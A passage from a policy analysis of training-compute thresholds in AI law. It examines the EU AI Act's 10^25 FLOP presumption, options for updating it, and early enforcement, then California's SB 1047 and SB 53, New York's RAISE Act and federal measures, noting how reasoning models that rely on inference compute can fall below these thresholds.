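Erben and colleagues' forecasts range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. Even the lowest forecast is above their target, so if one accepts the target, the uncertainty doesn't weaken the case for a higher threshold. But their chart covers only the 10^25 threshold, so it doesn't show how many models would remain above a threshold of 10^26.

The forecasts are also cumulative, so they may overstate the regulator's future work. If 12 new models crossed the threshold every year, the total would reach 36 after three years, but the regulator would have only 12 new models to examine each year. Older models would still need some supervision while they stayed on the market, but probably less than new ones.

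In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published in April 2026, Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI policy for the news service MLex, wrote that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. This expectation fits the lower part of the forecast much better than the upper part, though it is not a count.

### Ways to keep the figure current

Erben and colleagues compare three ways of updating the threshold. One is to tie it to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This method needs no new decision when the largest run changes, but developers could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover a planned model. A leading company could also move the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run. The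 method also doesn't account for better algorithms.

Another way is to hold reviews at fixed dates, with time for consultation. If reviews are six months apart, each has to allow for training compute roughly doubling before the next one. A threshold that is right for the end of that period is about twice as high as it should be at the start, so it misses some models in the meantime.

A permanent expert body could instead monitor developments continuously and propose changes when needed. Erben and colleagues lean toward this in their main text, although they recommend reviews twice a year in their summary. The two are compatible if permanent staff prepare the reviews. They also suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. Training runs take two to six months, so without this warning a new threshold could take effect halfway through a developer's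 run.

### Pressure from governments and companies

Political pressure was also mostly for a higher threshold, but for other reasons. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers contest their classification, so these experts presumably wanted an easier or broader procedure. The Commission planned to brief the member states at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025.

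None of the reported demands would have dealt with inference. Governments worried that the threshold would cover too many models, but the problem raised by o1 was that it could miss capable ones.

Some companies argued for capability tests but asked to keep compute for the time being. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* is an unsigned response to the Commission's consultation that appears in the German parliament's lobby register. Several of its requests would benefit companies that host other developers' models on their own platforms, though this doesn't identify the author. The response calls capability evaluations the best measure of a model's generality and capabilities. It accepts training compute in the near term because compute offers "important legal certainty", while benchmarks saturate, developers keep replacing them, and there is no standard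 way to use them. It rejects the amount of training data and the amount invested in a model as even worse measures.

The author asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP by delegated act, preferably before 2 August 2025, and to add a capability test as an optional alternative. If the provider could choose which test applied, a company with a model above the compute threshold would use the capability test when it expected a low score. A company with a capable model below the threshold would have no reason to use it. The option would then mainly exempt models from the heaviest duties, and test results are least reliable when used for that purpose.

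The response also commented on a capability test in the draft code of practice. The draft would not require a provider to repeat the safety work for a model derived from one that had already been through it, if the new model scored no higher than the original on general benchmarks and met several other conditions. The author wanted to require only that the new model score no higher in a majority of categories. The six categories listed in the response include software engineering and the ability to plan and use tools autonomously, which are both useful in a cyberattack. A derived model could improve in both and still pass this part of the test. The draft's other conditions would still exclude changes that the provider expected to make the model generally more capable.

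The Commission's final guidelines of July 2025 made some of the changes the author had asked for. Under the draft, a company that modified another company's model could take on the heaviest duties if the modification brought the model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP. Adding 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to the example model would have been enough. The final version generally uses the one-third rule instead. But the Commission kept the duty to count private synthetic data, which the author had called technically infeasible to track, and it did not change the threshold.

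### The argument from technological neutrality

A more basic criticism concerned the use of compute at all. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) judged the Act by the principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. The project received support or input from Amazon, Microsoft, the IT company TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT. CERRE states that these members are not responsible for the contents, but Amazon and Microsoft have a commercial interest in how the EU regulates AI models.

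According to Meyers and colleagues, the original proposal regulated AI systems by how people use them. ChatGPT's arrival during the negotiations led legislators to add separate rules for general-purpose models, with compute thresholds to identify them. Meyers and colleagues question whether a lot of training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for a model to be risky. They expect training compute to become a worse measure of risk as developers use more distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models, and they recommend that the AI Office reconsider the measure.

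Their criticism applies well to o1. Two developers can build equally capable systems, one through more training and the other through longer answers, and the presumption may apply only to the first. But the legal criterion behind the presumption, high-impact capabilities, doesn't depend on either method. The law is therefore much more neutral between the two methods than the threshold is, provided the Commission uses its power to designate models below the threshold. Reconsidering the threshold also leaves the harder problem of choosing a measure that a developer can calculate before training starts.

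### Other priorities

In February 2026 the Commission ranked the further rules it wanted to adopt under the Act that year. Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the priorities included regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision, and procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating a model as presenting systemic risk. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. LexisNexis also says it was unclear whether the lower-ranked items would have to wait until after 2026.

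This order was unhelpful for models that rely on inference. A review could raise or lower the threshold, but from clearer designation criteria the provider of a model below it could have learned which test results or user numbers would bring the model under the heaviest duties. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and governments. He presented the issue as an early test of whether the Act could adapt to the market and still be predictable.

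The EU did amend the Act that summer, through a package called the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists its main changes. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. From December 2026, it also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Neither this list nor Meyers and colleagues' summary of the original proposal mentions the compute threshold. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels mainly bought time, though her complaint is about the demands on high-risk systems.

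Leaving the threshold out of the Omnibus would be consistent with Bertuzzi's July 2025 report that the Commission preferred to revise it separately from the wider simplification of digital rules. That preference and the February ranking are the best-documented reasons for the delay, but neither is an argument that 10^25 is the right number.

Other explanations are plausible but have to be inferred. The Commission may have wanted stable rules for the start of enforcement in August 2026. It may also have seen no agreement on the threshold's purpose, since a regulator tracking fixed abilities and one tracking the frontier would move it in opposite directions. It could also wait, because the Act lets it correct wrong classifications model by model.

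### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and another covered copyright and training data. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the safety questions went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms.

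This weakens the argument that the threshold must be high because officials can study only a few models. The AI Office seems to have limited its work by choosing which companies to question first, without changing the number of models in the class. Virkkunen also said that assessing the models was becoming harder and required a lot of expertise and time, so capacity is limited. But a threshold that is too low mainly burdens the companies, since every provider above it must carry out the duties whether or not the AI Office questions it.

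### Whether the existing powers are enough

Neither Mondaq nor TVN24 reports that the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or accepted a provider's argument for an exemption. Without a confirmed case of either, the best guide to these powers is how they are supposed to work.

The provider of a harmless model above the threshold can argue that the model does not present systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, along with anything else that affects its achieved or expected capabilities. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model counts as presenting systemic risk from the moment it met the legal condition, so a provider that waits for the decision before starting on its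 duties risks breaching them.

Rebuttal should become easier over time, because the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2023 but be ordinary by 2026. Its provider could show this with test results if the model already exists. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross the threshold. A provider that notifies the Commission at that point can offer only forecasts.

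The amount by which a model exceeds the threshold is also a poor guide for reasoning models. If reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as pre-training, the example model would exceed the threshold by only 8%. That small excess would seem to favour an exemption, but the reinforcement learning may have made the model highly capable.

Reviewing rebuttals one by one would also take more staff time than correcting the threshold. If 100 providers contested their classification and each case took an official two weeks, the AI Office would need 200 weeks of work, or about four years for one person. A delegated act raising the threshold could settle most of those cases at once. Erben and colleagues and the governments therefore have a good argument that the existing powers are not enough to deal with models the threshold wrongly captures.

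The Commission has the power it needs to act on a capable model below the threshold, but it may not notice the model. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models outside the systemic-risk class have no duty to monitor their models after release or to report serious incidents. The Commission therefore automatically learns least about the class of models in which it would search for ones it had missed.

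The AI Office can still demand information to check compliance, in addition to the documentation that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep and give to the authorities. If the example model's provider published unusually high test scores, the office could request the documents and run its own evaluation. But there is no published score at which designation should follow, so the office would have to decide without one whether to assign its limited staff to that model.

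The benchmark method of Hobbhahn and colleagues could supply such a score, and the Commission could adopt it by delegated act. The Commission has not yet decided to do so, and in February 2026 it gave the designation criteria a lower priority.

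## Why American lawmakers kept training thresholds

American lawmakers had to choose a threshold again in each new measure, whereas the European Commission could keep its threshold by leaving a review unfinished. Within five months of o1's release, California's governor vetoed a bill with a 10^26 threshold, and President Trump revoked an executive order that used the same figure. California and New York later wrote that figure into law.

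### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, 17 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the debate centred on whether to set the threshold by the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of those factors. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

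Newsom did not mention inference, reasoning models or o1. His point about small models fits o1-mini, but it applies equally to a drug-design tool like MegaSyn, which researchers had shown in 2022 could be misused. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that o1 influenced him.

He also complained that the bill was too broad because it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted the law to consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. Such tests don't depend on training compute, so they would treat o1 and an older model alike. But they would do little about the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because someone could use the example model to plan a cyberattack from home, outside high-risk settings such as hospitals and banks.

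West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had defended its scope by stressing that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, which would exempt most smaller startups. This doesn't answer Newsom's objection, because a threshold that spares small companies can still miss dangerous models.

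Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted any law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and asked a group of academics to write one. Their analysis became the California report of June 2025.

### Two federal thresholds that disappeared

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 seems to have had little to do with whether its threshold of 10^26 operations was a good measure of risk. Pistillo and colleagues describe the order as one of many that President Trump revoked upon entering office. A later order told agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's AI policy.

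The threshold had barely begun to operate. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers training large models with possible uses in cyberattacks, and it was considering training compute as one of the criteria. It proposed detailed reporting rules for the threshold on 11 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced o1. Pistillo and colleagues called the fate of both proposals uncertain after the revocation.

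The Biden administration used the figure again in January 2025, in an export rule called the AI diffusion framework. Besides restricting chip exports, the rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example model's weights would have been exempt, however well the model performed with long answers. In May 2025, shortly before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with other countries, rather than any problem with measuring training compute.

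### California returns to 10^26

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing dangerous models, and instead required developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The version before the legislature in July 2025 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but used it to identify developers rather than individual models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing that month, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model above the threshold. The developer's duties also covered its other foundation models, although it could exclude some by explaining why they posed no material catastrophic risk.

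This was close to the intermediate step that Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested, in which training compute determines which companies are covered and the duties then apply to the whole company. Under the July text, a developer that had trained both the example model and a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have had to publish a transparency report for each, because training the larger one had made it a large developer. The rule would therefore have covered a small reasoning model from a leading company without anyone having to measure inference compute.

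The committee then added a revenue test. It quoted the California report's advice that compute thresholds may work best as an initial filter, and said that Wiener had agreed "in response to these concerns" to also require annual revenue above $100 million. The figure came from a transparency proposal by Anthropic. The revenue test avoids burdening startups, as the committee wanted. But it doesn't address the report's other warning, that compute can miss important models, because an additional requirement can only reduce the number of developers the law covers.

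The revenue test also went against the report's caution about ordinary measures of company size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that caution to the legislature. They wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model.

### What changed in September

The bill changed substantially on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for a second hearing, lists the amendments made since July "to address opposition concerns". Three of them affected the trigger:

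- The revenue line rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Foundation models below 10^26 operations dropped out of the main duties, even if a large developer had built them.
- The Attorney General lost the power to change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The state's Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature.

The second change mattered most for how the law treated inference. The developer with two models would now have to report only on the larger one, even if long answers made the smaller one perform like a model trained above the threshold.

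The record of how this happened is incomplete. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the 11 September hearing, records Wiener telling members that limiting the requirements to models above 10^26 was "consistent with what we did with SB 1047 last year". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Neither said who had asked to exclude smaller models, and nobody at the hearing mentioned inference.

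In its analysis, the committee named two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, among its examples of modern frontier models. It then said that frontier models are generally those that need the most computation to train. By Caparelli Piochi's estimate, R1's training compute was about a twenty-ninth of the bill's threshold, so R1 would not have counted as a "frontier model" under the bill.

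LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states.

In signing SB 53, Newsom accepted the same compute figure he had criticised in SB 1047, and the new law did nothing more to cover smaller, specialised models. But it placed lighter duties and penalties on developers above the threshold. SB 53 has no ban on release and no audit requirement, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for any model that met the main cost test. The change is consistent with Heim and Koessler's argument that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, although Newsom may have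 had other reasons for signing.

### Two levels of duty

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and kinds of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

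A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding this status by splitting itself up. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. The civil penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but do not face that fine for neglecting them.

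A company with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have had the full duties under July's $100 million revenue threshold. After the September change, the final law requires it to publish only the short report, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

At the hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener about malicious actors with less than $500 million in revenue. He replied that lawmakers were striking a balance and didn't want to place the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI. He added that training a model with 10^26 operations is very expensive, so few laboratories do it. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, pointed to the bill's whistleblower protections.

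Those whistleblower protections are the main part of the law that still covers smaller models. A frontier developer may not punish an employee responsible for addressing safety risks who reports a specific and substantial danger from any of its foundation models. The law also encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. Neither provision would apply to a company that had trained nothing larger than the example model.

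### Capability tests after the trigger

SB 53 treats capability thresholds as something developers must disclose. A large frontier developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests models against them, and how it responds to the results.

The committee's reasons, given in July, were that thresholds show which risks a developer takes seriously and that outside experts can test a model against them to check the developer's claims. One of its examples was the safety document for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, in which the company reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Legislators thus had evidence that reasoning models were approaching a dangerous capability. The committee used it to argue for more disclosure by companies the law already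 covered, and did not suggest that such a result should bring a new company under the law.

Another amendment in July would have required large developers to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds the developer had set. The final law does not include this requirement. Companies can also choose their own thresholds, so their disclosures may be hard to compare.

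Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes one opponent, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, that asked for a threshold based on capabilities, deployment context and specific uses. The group was criticizing a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the September text of the bill did not contain. It did not propose a test or a score, so a legislator who agreed with its criticism would still have had to find something to put in the bill.

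### The annual review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This follows the California report's advice that lawmakers be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its level. According to the September analysis, the department may propose capability-based criteria, because more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model and compute may not remain the best proxy for risk.

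The law requires the department to consider similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested parties, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how easily they can tell, and whether outsiders can verify it. The last three criteria closely match the properties the California report used to compare thresholds, and training compute does well on all three. Total inference does badly because nobody knows it before customers use the model. A capability test may still be workable, because the law refers to what a developer can determine before it begins to "train or deploy" a model, and a developer could run the test after training and before release. That would be too late to protect the training run.

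The department is also supposed to keep the definitions focused on models at the frontier and on well-resourced developers. The July version had also required the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal for managing the risk if he found that less wealthy developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The final law replaced this requirement with a legislative finding that these developers' models may pose a significant risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

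Moving the power to the legislature also slows any change. If the department recommended a capability trigger at the end of 2026 and legislators passed it in September 2027, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than three years after o1's release. A bill with an urgency clause could take effect sooner.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the 10^26 threshold with a test of compute spending and a separate rule for distilled models. The Assembly committee noted that the act lacked California's mechanism for updating the definitions. The act's penalties were much higher than California's, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

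A spending test and a revenue test can select different companies. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP costs $84 million in compute. New York's June text would not have counted it as a frontier model, because the cost is below $100 million, but California's law would, and a developer with $1 billion in revenue would have full duties under that law. A startup that spent $150 million on training before it had any customers would have had full duties under New York's text but only the lighter ones under California's law.

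Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments kept the 10^26 threshold and replaced the spending test for developers with a $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The bill uses compute to select which systems the government tests, as Heim and Koessler recommend, but models below the threshold would not be tested.

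The table compares the instruments whose scope and updating rules differ most:

| Instrument | Compute line | Second test | Who may update it | Inference or capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | None in the interim conditions | Secretary of Commerce | Capability in the general definition, none in the interim conditions |
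| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | More than $100 million in training compute | A state agency, for the compute figures | None |
| SB 53, as amended in July 2025 | 10^26, for any one of the developer's models | $100 million in revenue | Attorney General | None |
| SB 53, final | 10^26, for each model | $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | None |
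| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 10^26 | More than $100 million in compute, with a separate rule for distilled models | Legislature | None |

### How well the record explains the choice

The best-documented reason is to spare small companies. Wiener gave it in 2024 and again in 2025, the committee repeated it, and SB 53's findings cite "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised its exemptions for the same reason. But this explains the revenue test better than the compute threshold. If a law already exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heavier duties, a compute threshold isn't needed to protect startups from them. The threshold then mainly excludes large companies that don't build frontier models, and the smaller models of companies that do.

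A revenue test will continue to protect small companies as compute gets cheaper and more of them can afford training runs above the 10^26 threshold.

Lawmakers also copied earlier measures, which explains why they chose 10^26. Wiener cited consistency with SB 1047, and the committee wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the California report. When Pistillo and colleagues wrote about the executive order and SB 1047, they knew of no model above 10^26, so the threshold originally applied only to future models. But Ord estimated that Grok 4's post-training alone had reached it by July 2025. SB 53 therefore probably covered existing models, even though others had chosen its threshold to exceed the compute of any model at the time.

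Copying the 10^26 threshold from one law to another may also make it harder to change. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as the state law's purposes allow. If Congress passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, California would have a legal reason to keep its threshold at 10^26.

There is less direct evidence that lawmakers kept the threshold so that developers could know before training whether the law would cover them. SB 53 lists this certainty as a criterion for future definitions, and the California report discusses it at length, but Wiener did not use it to defend the existing threshold at the September hearing. It is still a good reason for the law's design. SB 53 regulates the security of unreleased weights and the internal use of models, so a developer needs to know whether it is covered before it has anything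 to release. Both of the law's tests allow this, because a company can calculate its planned compute and already knows last year's revenue.

Industry clearly influenced how few companies the law covers, but it is not clear that it influenced the choice of training compute as the measure. Opponents won a higher revenue threshold and a weaker updating power, and the committee took its original revenue figure from Anthropic. But the Chamber of Progress asked for capability criteria, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to the revenue test and, in the passages the committee quoted, did not ask for a different compute figure. None of these groups argued for training compute over inference compute.

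Lawmakers may also have kept training thresholds because they had no agreed alternative, but this is mostly an inference. The California report had called capability tests promising but questioned which ones could be trusted. SB 53 leaves each large developer to define its own thresholds, which would be consistent with legislators having no common test to adopt. On inference, Pistillo and colleagues had warned that developers rarely published the necessary data, that new techniques could make inference more efficient, and that less was known about how inference compute relates to capability. These were real obstacles in 2025, but legislators at the September hearing debated which companies should carry the burden and did not discuss these obstacles or which models a training threshold would miss.
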